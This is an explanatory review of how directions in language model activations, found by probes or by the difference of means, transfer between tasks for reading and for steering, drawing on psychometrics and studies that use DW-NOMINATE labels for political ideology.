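# Transfer of learned representation directions across tasks in language models

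## Directions in activations and what it means for one to transfer

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of these numbers along which a concept varies, such as true against false or liberal against conservative. They can use the direction to measure the concept while the model runs, or add it to the activations to change what the model writes. They find the direction using one task, the source task, and often want to apply it to another, the target task. For example, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) obtained a political direction in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* from prompts that asked for statements by named members of the US Congress. The direction transfers if it still works on a target task, such as when the same model rates a news article for bias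 or rewrites a paragraph.

This kind of work requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Kim and colleagues caution that their findings from models with about seven billion parameters may not hold for larger ones, and the same caution applies to most of the literature on transfer.

### From text to activations

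A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "cat", which might become token number 1777 and then a vector that starts with 0.41. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer mixes in information from the surrounding text, so the vector for "bank" becomes different in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

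The vector that runs through the layers at each position is the residual stream. A layer adds to it and leaves the rest in place. Most of the traffic between tokens goes through attention heads, small components that work in parallel within a layer and bring in information from other positions. A feed-forward network (MLP) then transforms each position on its own. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Kim and colleagues write layer l as

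rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + Σₕ Qₗₕ xₗₕ + MLP(rₗ₋₁ + Σₕ Qₗₕ xₗₕ)

Here r is the residual stream, xₗₕ is the output of head h in layer l, and the matrix Qₗₕ maps that output from the head's smaller space back into the stream.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one place in the network, either the residual stream after a layer or the output of a single attention head. Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Some heads are far more informative than others. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to tell true from false answers using each head of the similar LLaMA-7B. Many heads did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy.

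### Concepts as directions

The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is older than today's chat models. In word vectors from the early 2010s, the step from "woman" to "man" was roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king", which suggested a direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the general claim as the "linear representation hypothesis". The strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, is almost certainly false, since some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version holds only that some features are directions, and it is hard to refute because any failed case can be treated as an exception.

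For this reason Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, place in the network, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can matter a great deal. In one of their cases, researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a small model that had learned the board game Othello. The classifiers told black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99 per cent when they changed the labels to "mine" and "yours". The dataset matters as well. One set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in an early test and under 30 per cent in a larger one.

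### Two ways to find a direction

Any direction θ gives an activation x a score, the dot product θ·x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Finding a direction for a trait means choosing θ so that the score tracks the trait.

One way is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts a label from activations. Suppose there are N prompts, with activations xᵢ and labels yᵢ. Ridge regression chooses the θ that minimises

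Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The sum penalises wrong predictions. The other term penalises large coefficients, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without this term, a probe with many coefficients and few examples would fit noise. Kim and colleagues fitted one such probe per attention head, with labels from DW-NOMINATE, a scale that places members of Congress from liberal to conservative by their recorded votes.

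The other way needs no fitting. With two classes of examples, one takes the average activation of each and subtracts:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

This is the difference of means. It ignores how widely the activations spread within each class, and a probe does not. The two methods are nevertheless close relatives. For two-class labels, once activations and labels are centred on their averages, the ridge solution points along

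(C + kI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where C is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix and k grows with λ. A very heavy penalty therefore gives back the difference of means. A light penalty lets the probe discount those coordinates in which members of the same class vary a lot. If the two means differ by (1, 1) and the within-class variances are 1 and 4, with no correlation, an unpenalised probe points along (1, 0.25).

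That tilt helps classification but may make the probe a worse estimate of the direction that encodes the trait. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes how the tilt arises with logistic regression, another common linear probe. Suppose the data also vary along a second feature whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. The probe then tilts away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the second feature, even when that feature is statistically independent of truth in the data.

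### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Li and colleagues set out the form that much later work borrowed:

x′ = x + α σ θ

In this formula, x is the original activation, x′ is its replacement and θ is the direction. The factor σ is the standard deviation of activations along θ, measured beforehand, and the steering strength α is the number of standard deviations to move the activation along θ. In the political case, a negative α pushes towards liberal text and a positive α towards conservative text. The procedure repeats for every token the model generates, usually in a few dozen of the most predictive heads.

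On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Li and colleagues scored answers for being both true and informative. The score rose and then fell as the steering strength α increased. They connect this result to a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, since a model can be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything. Steering strengths are also not comparable across studies. For example, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) scales the push by the length of the activation, so the same number there means a different push.

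### Decoding, reading transfer and steering transfer

Saying that a model "has a direction" for a trait can mean three things. The weakest is that the trait can be decoded, meaning that a probe trained on the source task predicts it on held-out examples from that task. Reading transfer requires that the same direction, without refitting, also predicts the trait from activations on the target task. Steering transfer requires that adding the direction to the model's activations during the target task changes its behaviour in the intended way.

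Decoding does not guarantee reading transfer, because a probe will use anything that correlates with the label in the source data. Marks and Tegmark give an example with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". For LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of these statements correlated at 0.85 with how probable the model found the text. After they inserted "not", the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely completion of "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had learned to detect probable text would therefore classify the plain statements accurately but misclassify the negated ones. Failures of this kind did occur in earlier work on truth probes, and testing on held-out source examples did not reveal them, because those examples contain the same correlation and accuracy on them was high.

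Decoding can also fail to carry over to steering because later layers may not use the information that a probe finds in an activation. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and only an intervention can test whether the model uses it. With LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues found a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of probes and the accuracy of the model's answers. They then steered along several directions, tuning the strength for each. The score for true and informative answers was 30.5 per cent without steering, 31.2 with a random direction, only 34.8 with the probe's direction, and 42.3 with the difference of means.

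Sadeghi and Becker tested this more strictly in three current open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a graded series of directions from a probe to the difference of means, and compared how strongly each direction steered the model when the side effects were equal. They measured side effects as the change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, against 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. But in every model, directions nearer the difference of means steered better. The size of the gap depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means, while for sentiment it did about as well. Researchers therefore need to test whether a good probe also steers well.

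A direction can also transfer to different degrees for reading and for steering. The clearest measurements are of transfer between models, which is harder than transfer between tasks because a fitted map must first translate one model's activations into another's. Sadeghi and Becker found that a translated probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe, while the translated difference of means kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. Steering lost more in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the twelve were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance, and part of the loss may come from the map.

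Li and colleagues ran an early test of whether steering transfers between tasks. They applied the directions and settings from TruthfulQA unchanged to three other question sets. Multiple-choice accuracy rose modestly on all three, from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU. They concluded that the directions may transfer at least in part.

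### A two-dimensional example

A two-dimensional example shows how a transfer can be partial. Suppose activations have only two coordinates and the source task yields the direction (1, 0). Suppose also that behaviour on the target task depends on the activation only through its dot product with the vector (0.5, 0.87), called the target's readout. Both vectors have length 1, up to rounding.

A push of 4 along the source direction adds (4, 0) to the activation, which changes the readout by 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 2. The same push along the target's own direction would change it by 4. The ratio of these changes, one half, is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, here 60 degrees. In general, for directions of length 1, the change in the readout equals the size of the push times the cosine, whatever the activation was beforehand.

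| Target readout | Cosine with (1, 0) | Effect of a push of 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | +4 | full transfer |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | +2 | partial transfer |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | no transfer |
| (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | −2 | reversed sign |

The last row is the most concerning case in practice, because steering with such a direction has a real and repeatable effect that is the opposite of the one intended.

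Reading transfer similarly depends on how far apart the target's two classes lie along the source direction, and every case in the table occurs in real models. Marks and Tegmark studied plain and negated statements about cities in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false separated in opposite directions for the two kinds of statement. The two directions were at right angles further on and aligned in later layers.

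*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation based on two components. The first, g, points from false to true in all statements. The second, p, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. In the simplest case, a direction learned only from affirmative statements is g + p, while true and false negated statements separate along g − p. If g and p are at right angles, the dot product of these two mixtures is ‖g‖² − ‖p‖², which is zero when the components are equally strong, negative when p is stronger and positive when g is stronger.

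All of this assumes a linear readout, but the layers between an intervention and the output are not linear. The assumption can still work for small pushes. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of a push along the difference of means has any effect, and used this to predict where along their series of directions steering would work best. The prediction held in all six combinations of model and concept. It was not right in every respect, since for sentiment an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference of means, although that advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and the steering used matching texts.

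The cosine between a steering vector and a probe also depends on the choice of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the two are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. A steering vector is a displacement and a probe is a rule for turning activations into scores, so a change of coordinates affects them differently. If we double the scale of the second coordinate in the earlier example, the push remains (4, 0), but the readout has to become (0.5, 0.435) to give every activation the same score as before. The push still changes that score by 2, but the cosine rises from 0.5 to about 0.75.

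Such a change of scale need not alter what the model computes. In the layer equation above, one can stretch the output of an attention head and shrink the matrix Q to compensate exactly. The angle between two directions in a head therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. The measured change in behaviour on the target task does not depend on this choice.

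## How latent scales measure a trait

Testing a direction on a new task requires labels for the trait and a way to score the model's behaviour. Nobody can directly observe how conservative a senator or a model is, only how the senator voted on a bill or how the model answered a question about taxes. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, treats such a trait as a latent variable, a quantity estimated from many answers, votes or ratings. Political scientists do the same with legislators. Kim and colleagues took the labels for their probes from such a scale, so a fault in the scale may carry over into the direction.

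### The two-parameter model

Item response theory grew out of clinical psychology and educational testing. It gives the probability of each answer from a person's trait level and the properties of the item, which is a single question or statement. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, apply it to language models that answer test questions. In a political questionnaire, agreement takes the place of a correct answer. Under the two-parameter model, a person with trait level t agrees with probability

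P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

The difficulty b is the trait level at which a person is as likely to agree as not. The discrimination a sets how steeply the probability of agreement rises around that point. Suppose the item is "The government should cut income tax", with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, and a mildly conservative person has a trait level t of 0.5. Then a(t − b) is 0.75, exp(−0.75) is about 0.47, and the probability of agreement is 1/(1 + 0.47), or 0.68. A mildly liberal person at −0.5 agrees with probability 0.32. With a discrimination of only 0.5, the two probabilities would be 0.56 and 0.44, and it would be hard to tell from one answer which person gave it.

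Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, follow a convention used by many psychometricians and multiply the discrimination by 1.702. The same three numbers then give 0.78.

The trait levels and item properties are both unknown, so a program estimates them from the table of answers. Takayama and Shimizu hold the item properties fixed and find the trait levels that best fit the answers, then hold the trait levels fixed and update the item properties, and repeat until the estimates settle. The answers don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding 1 to every trait level and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does doubling them while halving the discriminations. A trait level of 0.5 therefore has meaning only relative to the people and items used to fix the scale.

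### DW-NOMINATE

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, the method behind DW-NOMINATE, in the early 1980s. It uses roll-call votes, which record how each member of Congress voted. Everson, Valelly and Wiseman, in *NOMINATE and American Political History*, explain the idea with a defence budget. A moderately hawkish legislator wants to spend $300 billion, likes $250 billion less and likes $200 billion less still. The preferred outcome, $300 billion, is the legislator's ideal point. If the choice is between $299 billion and $301 billion, the legislator is about equally likely to vote for either. If it is between $300 billion and $200 billion, the legislator will nearly always vote for $300 billion. The legislator may occasionally vote the other way for reasons outside the model, which treats such votes as random error.

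The procedure searches for positions of legislators and outcomes that make the recorded votes as probable as possible, so members who often vote together end up close to each other. It uses almost every roll call, excluding only those with a minority smaller than 2.5 per cent. DW-NOMINATE, the "dynamic, weighted" version, also places different Congresses on a common scale. Its first dimension runs from liberal, near −1, to conservative, near +1.

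Ideal point models closely resemble a questionnaire in which legislators are the respondents and bills are the items. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) describes a common version that gives each bill a polarity and a popularity. The two-parameter model's a(t − b) expands to at − ab, so polarity corresponds to the discrimination a and popularity to −ab. Unlike discrimination in an ordinary test, polarity can be negative, because a yes vote on a liberal bill is evidence of a liberal position. DW-NOMINATE assumes that a legislator's satisfaction with an outcome falls off in a bell shape around their ideal point. A legislator very far from both outcomes is therefore nearly indifferent between them, and the predicted probability of a yes vote moves back towards 50%, whereas in the two-parameter model the prediction only becomes more certain as the legislator's position becomes more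 extreme.

Critics mostly object to what roll calls leave out. Party leaders influence which bills reach the floor and can hold back those that would split their party. Members also abstain for strategic reasons. *Semantic Scaling* (2024) concludes that the scores may poorly represent factions that lack power over the agenda. Caughey and Schickler (2016) argue that the scores are hard to interpret in periods such as the 1920s, when party lines did not match the main ideological divisions. They also find that a more flexible item response model fits Southern Democrats of the New Deal era better, because DW-NOMINATE does not allow for rapid or back-and-forth ideological change. McCarty (2016), in *In Defense of DW-NOMINATE*, accepts that many criticisms are valid but argues that critics often overstate their practical importance.

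Another difficulty is circularity. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) finds that moderate legislators are less loyal to their party on roll calls, whether moderation is measured with NOMINATE, which is itself based on roll calls, or with a consensus score that draws on several kinds of data. The relationship is stronger with NOMINATE, which suggests that using roll calls to measure both moderation and loyalty inflates it. A direction has the same advantage when researchers test it on the same kind of material that supplied its labels.

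### Four tests, and their counterparts for directions

Psychometricians have standard tests for whether a scale measures what its name implies. Each has a counterpart for directions.

| Test | Question about a scale | Question about a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Would a second measurement give the same score? | Do other prompts, or another half of the data, give the same projection and the same direction? |
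| Dimensionality | Can one number account for the answers? | Can one direction account for the trait, or does it take several? |
| Convergent and discriminant validity | Do the scores agree with other measures of the trait, and not with measures of other traits? | Does the projection track the trait on other instruments, and not refusal, formality or party label? |
| Measurement invariance | Do people with the same trait level answer alike in every group? | Does the same projection mean the same trait level in both tasks? |

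**Reliability** is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in the trait. One way to estimate it is to split the items in half and compare the scores from each half. Noise weakens every correlation with other measures. Suppose each score is a true value plus an error, and the errors on two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true values. The errors then add to the variance of each measure but not to the covariance between them, and it follows that

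observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose projections onto a borrowed direction correlate at 0.42 with scores on a target questionnaire, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. With these reliabilities, even a perfect correlation between the traits would appear as only √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75. Dividing 0.42 by 0.75 gives a corrected correlation of 0.56.

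The correction can mislead when the errors are not independent. If the same prompt wording affects both measures, the shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further. The corrected figure also describes the underlying traits rather than the noisy projection, so someone who classifies articles with the projection is still relying on a correlation of 0.42.

Researchers have disagreed about how many dimensions are needed to describe voting in Congress. The first NOMINATE dimension correctly predicts about 83 per cent of votes, and adding a second raises this only to 85. However, *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (2011) cites work that usually found at least five dimensions. Everson and colleagues give the case of Southern Democrats in the 1930s who supported liberal economic policy but voted against anti-lynching bills. A single number cannot represent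 both positions. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020) gives Bernie Sanders as a modern example. He looks fairly moderate when a model summarises the votes of one Senate session in one number, but he is the third most extreme Democrat under DW-NOMINATE, which uses two dimensions and several sessions.

Answers can fit one dimension well without sharing a single cause. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) shows that a latent-trait model and a network of items that directly influence each other can produce exactly the same probabilities. In depression, for instance, poor sleep may cause loss of energy, which may lower self-esteem, without any common cause behind all three. Similarly, a direction can predict many of a language model's political answers even if the model does not compute them all from one political variable.

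**Convergent validity** can look better than it is when a sample contains two well-separated groups. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) reports an early experiment in which ChatGPT compared pairs of US senators by ideology. Repeating the procedure gave nearly identical scores, with correlations of at least 0.997. The scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 across all senators, but at only 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Much of the overall correlation comes from the gap between the parties, which a measure of party membership alone would also capture. A political direction therefore also needs testing within each party. **Discriminant validity** further requires that the measure not track some other trait.

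**Measurement invariance** is the condition most directly relevant to reading transfer. Suppose the tax item from earlier has difficulty 0 in one country and 1 in another, where taxes are already low. A person at 0.5 on the scale agrees with probability 0.68 in the first country and 0.32 in the second. Anyone who compared the raw answers would wrongly conclude that people with the same trait level differ in the trait.

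Dhar and colleagues tested this condition for the ability of about 100 language models, using translations of a mathematics test and a general-knowledge test. They measured how well the ranking of items agreed across languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the mathematics test, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Checking separate halves of the models showed that noise within each language did not explain the gap. Particular items shifted in translation, so correcting for each language as a whole would not have solved the problem.

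The same problem can arise between tasks. Suppose the prompt format of an article-rating task raises every projection by 1 compared with simulated political statements. The projections still rank the articles correctly, and their correlation with the trait stays the same. But a projection of 2 on the rating task now means the same as a projection of 1 on the statements, so a threshold chosen on the statements will label too many articles conservative. Even if projections correlate well with the trait on both tasks, the scores may therefore not be comparable between them.

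### Refusal as a separate trait

Researchers can run these tests on a model's answers without looking at its activations. The results show how well the available instruments would work as target tasks.

A language model can decline to answer, which many questionnaires do not allow for. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, wrote 105 statements on US economic and social issues and let models respond freely. Another language model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". They then fitted a two-parameter model to the refusals. For the remaining answers they used an extension for ordered categories, in which the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" can vary from item to item. (Both formulas appear in the paper with a minus sign in the denominator where the logistic function has a plus, presumably a misprint.)

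Wachter and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, each in its original form and in versions further trained on liberal or conservative text. The original GPT-3.5 refused to answer 92.6 per cent of the time and the original Llama 55.0 per cent, while the four slanted versions refused between 0.4 and 12.6 per cent. When the original models did answer, each scored between its liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt earlier claims of partisan bias.

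That conclusion goes further than the data allow. GPT-3.5 refused 92.6 per cent of the time, which leaves only about eight of 105 answers to estimate its lean from, and refusing often is not the same as holding a balanced view. The calibration also relies on too few independent respondents. The 630 responses to each item came from 105 runs of each of six models, and as Takayama and Shimizu point out, asking one model repeatedly does not create independent respondents. Separating refusal from lean is still useful for steering experiments. If adding a political direction makes a model refuse less often, the number of conservative answers can rise even though the balance among its answers has not changed.

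### A questionnaire and a ballot

Switzerland allows an unusually direct test of convergent validity because its voters decide on concrete proposals several times a year. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 language models the Smartvote questionnaire, 75 policy questions that Swiss election candidates also answer, and compared the models with 184 elected members of parliament. He then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 federal referenda after giving them the official summaries, and compared their votes with the recommendations of six parties. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time in the main condition, which left eight models.

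For each model, Barmettler correlated the parties' left-to-right positions with how much the model agreed with them. The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote, so agreement fell towards the right. On the referenda it was +0.34, and most models agreed more with the centrist party Die Mitte than with any other. The correlation rose in all eight models. From Smartvote to the referenda, agreement fell by 37 percentage points for the Social Democrats and by 6 for the centre-right FDP.

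One reason may be that the ballot measures something besides left and right. Left-wing parties recommended change more often than others, so a model that tends to reject change will seem to move rightwards. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91 per cent of the progressive ones and 94 per cent of the conservative ones. Mistral Large behaved similarly. This is a failure of discriminant validity, but it cannot fully explain the shift, because the other six models voted yes about half the time and also shifted. The switch from a four-point scale to yes or no may account for some of the difference. Barmettler argues that the format could lower agreement but not reverse its direction, though he accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

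He also reports that a model's Smartvote position did not predict its political lean on the referenda, with a correlation of −0.25. This is weaker evidence than the average shift. With only eight models, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from −0.8 to 0.55, so a sizeable positive relationship is still possible. The models' Smartvote positions also varied less than those of the members of most parties. When respondents differ so little, noise makes up more of the variation, and even a good measure will predict poorly.

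The language of the ballot also affected some models' answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98 per cent of the referenda, but Mistral did so on only half. Researchers who calibrate a projection in German might therefore need to check it again in French.

### How stable a Political Compass position is

The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, scores answers to 62 propositions on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight open Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details. They read the probabilities of the four answers directly from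 the model, which removed the randomness of generating text.

The test is sensitive to response patterns unrelated to politics. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which looks clearly authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues cancelled this effect by averaging over reversed orders of the options and answer keys. However, with this correction, a model that ignores the propositions scores exactly in the centre, as a true moderate would.

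To tell the two apart, they measured the share of answers that pointed libertarian-left, which would be 50 per cent by chance. The smallest Gemma scored 50 per cent on both axes, so its central position reflected no measurable view. The largest Gemma scored 71 per cent on economic items and 70 on social ones. When it was prompted to be a centrist, its answers mostly became milder, and their direction changed much less. Its share of "strongly" answers on economic items fell from 61 to 21 per cent, while the share pointing left fell only from 71 to 64.

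Changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points but usually did not change the order of the personas that the researchers had asked it to adopt. As in the article-rating example, relative positions were more stable than absolute ones. Prompts also affected the two axes differently. When asked to be authoritarian and left-wing, the seven larger models gave left-leaning answers to 74 per cent of economic items on average, but authoritarian answers to only 48 per cent of social ones. A single left–right score would not show that the models followed the economic part of the request more often than the social part.

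Debevc and colleagues then had the models classify text under the same personas. For hate speech, the persona had a modest effect compared with model size and the group the text targeted. For sentiment towards debate topics, the models agreed most with the correct labels when given no persona or a centrist one. The effects depended on the task and dataset, not simply on the persona's place on the compass. The results show that a model's position on a questionnaire is a poor basis for predicting how it will classify text, but these personas came from prompts, so steering could still have a stronger effect.

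### What the disagreement implies for one political direction

The Swiss results make it unlikely that a single direction determines every political answer a model gives. If one did, different instruments should place the model in roughly the same position after correcting for scale and noise. Questionnaire and ballot answers may instead share a political component while each also depends on other things, such as caution about change or willingness to answer. A direction for the shared component would then transfer in part. A direction found from questionnaire answers might also include something specific to questionnaires, which could have no effect on ballot answers or the wrong effect.

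However, we cannot infer from this disagreement how well steering would transfer, because Barmettler compared the positions of different models, whereas a direction describes variation within one model. Two models can start from different positions on the referenda and still both move towards the left-wing recommendations when researchers steer them along a direction from Smartvote. Testing this requires steering the models, but most of those in his referendum experiment are closed, so outside researchers cannot steer them through their activations.

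Researchers can steer small open models, but a one-billion-parameter model may show no consistent position on a questionnaire. In that case, a direction taken from another task may appear to do nothing because the model does not respond to the content of the questions. A failed transfer is informative only if the target task's own direction, or at least a clear instruction in the prompt, can shift the same score.

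## Whether a political direction predicts ideology in new material

Researchers can test a political direction by comparing projections onto it with an outside measure of ideology, without asking the model any questions. Several political directions do well on such tests. The meaning of a good result depends on how much the material differs from the source task, and on whether something simpler than ideology, such as party membership, would produce the same numbers.

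### Probes trained on lawmakers' names

Kim and colleagues wrote one prompt each for the President and everyone who served in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), 552 politicians in total. Each prompt asked for a statement by the politician and then began the answer with "In 2019", the politician's name and "said that". They recorded the output of every attention head before the model had written any of the statement, so the probes' inputs were computed from only the name and some fixed wording.

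The probes were trained on a random half of the politicians and used to predict the DW-NOMINATE scores of the other half. The halves were then swapped. Spearman's rank correlation measured how well the order of the predictions matched the order of the true scores. Many heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8, and averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads did slightly better than any single head.

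| Rank correlation | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, best head, linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Politicians, best head, non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Politicians, average of 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| News outlets, same 32 heads, no retraining | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

Vicuna-7b is a further-trained version of Llama-2, so the three models are not fully independent. However, Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in the smaller Gemma-2-2b.

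The non-linear probes in the table are small neural networks with one hidden layer. If the models represented ideology along a curve, these probes should have predicted it better than a straight direction. They did slightly better in Vicuna, slightly worse in Mistral and equally well in Llama-2. However, each probe was trained on only 276 politicians, so it could have missed a subtle curve.

Among more than a thousand heads, one might predict almost any set of labels by chance. Kim and colleagues checked this by shuffling the scores among the politicians, and the best heads then reached a rank correlation of only about 0.15. Chance explains nearly all of that, since the best of 1,024 independent probes with no predictive power would reach about 0.14. They also replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls about three times across the scale, and the best heads reached about 0.55.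 Cubing the scores preserved their order, so the rank correlations hardly changed, but the share of variance the probes explained fell from about 0.82 to about 0.61. The probes therefore fit the real scale better than the distorted ones.

### What party alone would give

None of these checks separates ideology from party. Suppose Congress consists of two equal parties and every Democrat stands to the left of every Republican. Now take a probe that detects party perfectly but orders the members within each party at random. If we write ranks as fractions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), Democrats have an average rank of 1/4 and Republicans of 3/4, both in the true order and in the predicted one. Each party's average lies 1/4 from the overall average of 1/2, so the covariance between the two orders is (1/4)², or 1/16. Order within the parties adds nothing, because it is random.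 Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, and so

ρ = (1/16) / (1/12) = 0.75

With party shares of p and 1 − p, the result is 3p(1 − p), which is still 0.72 for a 60–40 split. A rank correlation of 0.85 therefore looks much less impressive in a two-party legislature than it would elsewhere.

The baseline correlation rises from 0.75 to 0.866 if the probe gives every member of a party exactly the same score, because the tied predicted ranks have a variance of only 1/16. A correlation of 0.866 is above the best single linear probe in all three models. Real probe scores contain noise that breaks such ties, so 0.75 is the fairer comparison.

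Differences within the parties account for a quarter of the variance in ranks. If a probe separates the parties perfectly, its overall correlation is 0.75 + 0.25w, where w is the average rank correlation within a party. Llama-2's correlation of 0.854 would then imply a w of about 0.42, and the 0.870 for its 32 best heads would imply about 0.48. This suggests the probes pick up some differences between moderate and extreme members of the same party, but it assumes perfect separation. Kim and colleagues don't report correlations within parties, although anyone could calculate them from the published data and code.

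Party could also account for much of what happened with the altered labels. If the two parties have average scores of −0.45 and 0.45, and scores within each party are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, party alone explains 90 per cent of the variance in the original scores but only about 55 per cent after cubing. This is a steeper fall than Kim and colleagues observed. Party can also help to predict the sine labels, since a Democrat at −0.4 gets a label of 0.76 and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96.

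The best evidence on whether models can rank politicians within a party comes from their answers. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023) asked a GPT model in plain language to place US senators on an ideological scale. The results correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97 overall, and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties. The pairwise comparisons in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* also produced correlations that were lower within parties but still substantial. Some models can therefore rank politicians of the same party, and the open models may too. But neither study examined activations, so they cannot show whether this knowledge lies along the direction a probe finds.

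### News outlets as a stronger test

Kim and colleagues next applied the same probes to 400 popular US news outlets. The new prompts asked for a statement from a news source and opened the answer with the outlet's name and "reported that". The labels came from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has groups of at least three analysts, balanced between left, centre and right, rate individual articles for slant. It combines these ratings into a score for each outlet. The rank correlations were 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720. (An appendix gives 0.765 for Llama-2 without explaining the difference.)

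This is a case of reading transfer, and it is more informative than the higher numbers for politicians. News outlets do not belong to a party or vote in Congress, so the probes could not succeed by recalling party membership or voting records. The outlets' labels rest on judgements of articles, which avoids the circularity of testing the probes on the same kind of scale they were trained on. Kim and colleagues also chose the 32 heads by their performance on politicians alone, so a lucky choice of heads cannot have inflated the result for outlets.

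A probe that only sorted the outlets into a left half and a right half would again reach a correlation of 0.75, and one that sorted them into equal thirds would reach 0.89 (1 − 1/k² for k equal groups). Correlations between 0.72 and 0.80 therefore show that the direction distinguishes left from right among news outlets, but not how finely. The two tasks are also similar, since both prompts contain a well-known name and a verb of speaking. The model may have seen many texts that describe Fox News as conservative or associate it with Republicans.

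### Essays and foreign parties

Politicians' names matter less when a probe is applied to text as the model writes it. Kim and colleagues had each model write 90 essays on nine disputed topics, without asking for any political perspective, and computed the projection at every token. In an essay on immigration by Mistral, the projection for one attention head was liberal while the text described the benefits of immigration and conservative while it described the problems. A probe that had only memorised the scores that go with politicians' names would not be expected to respond to arguments in this way. However, the evidence consists of selected examples, and Kim and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation to future work.

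The average readings also show why a reading of zero may not mean the same thing on different tasks. Averaged over the essays, all three models scored slightly conservative, at 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna. But GPT-4o rated short statements by the same models on the same topics as somewhat liberal. The prompts differed, so the models may have leaned differently in the two cases. Or the change from name prompts to running text may have shifted every projection to the right, as in the earlier article-rating example, which would make the average useless as a measure of a model's lean. Testing this would require essays with known slants.

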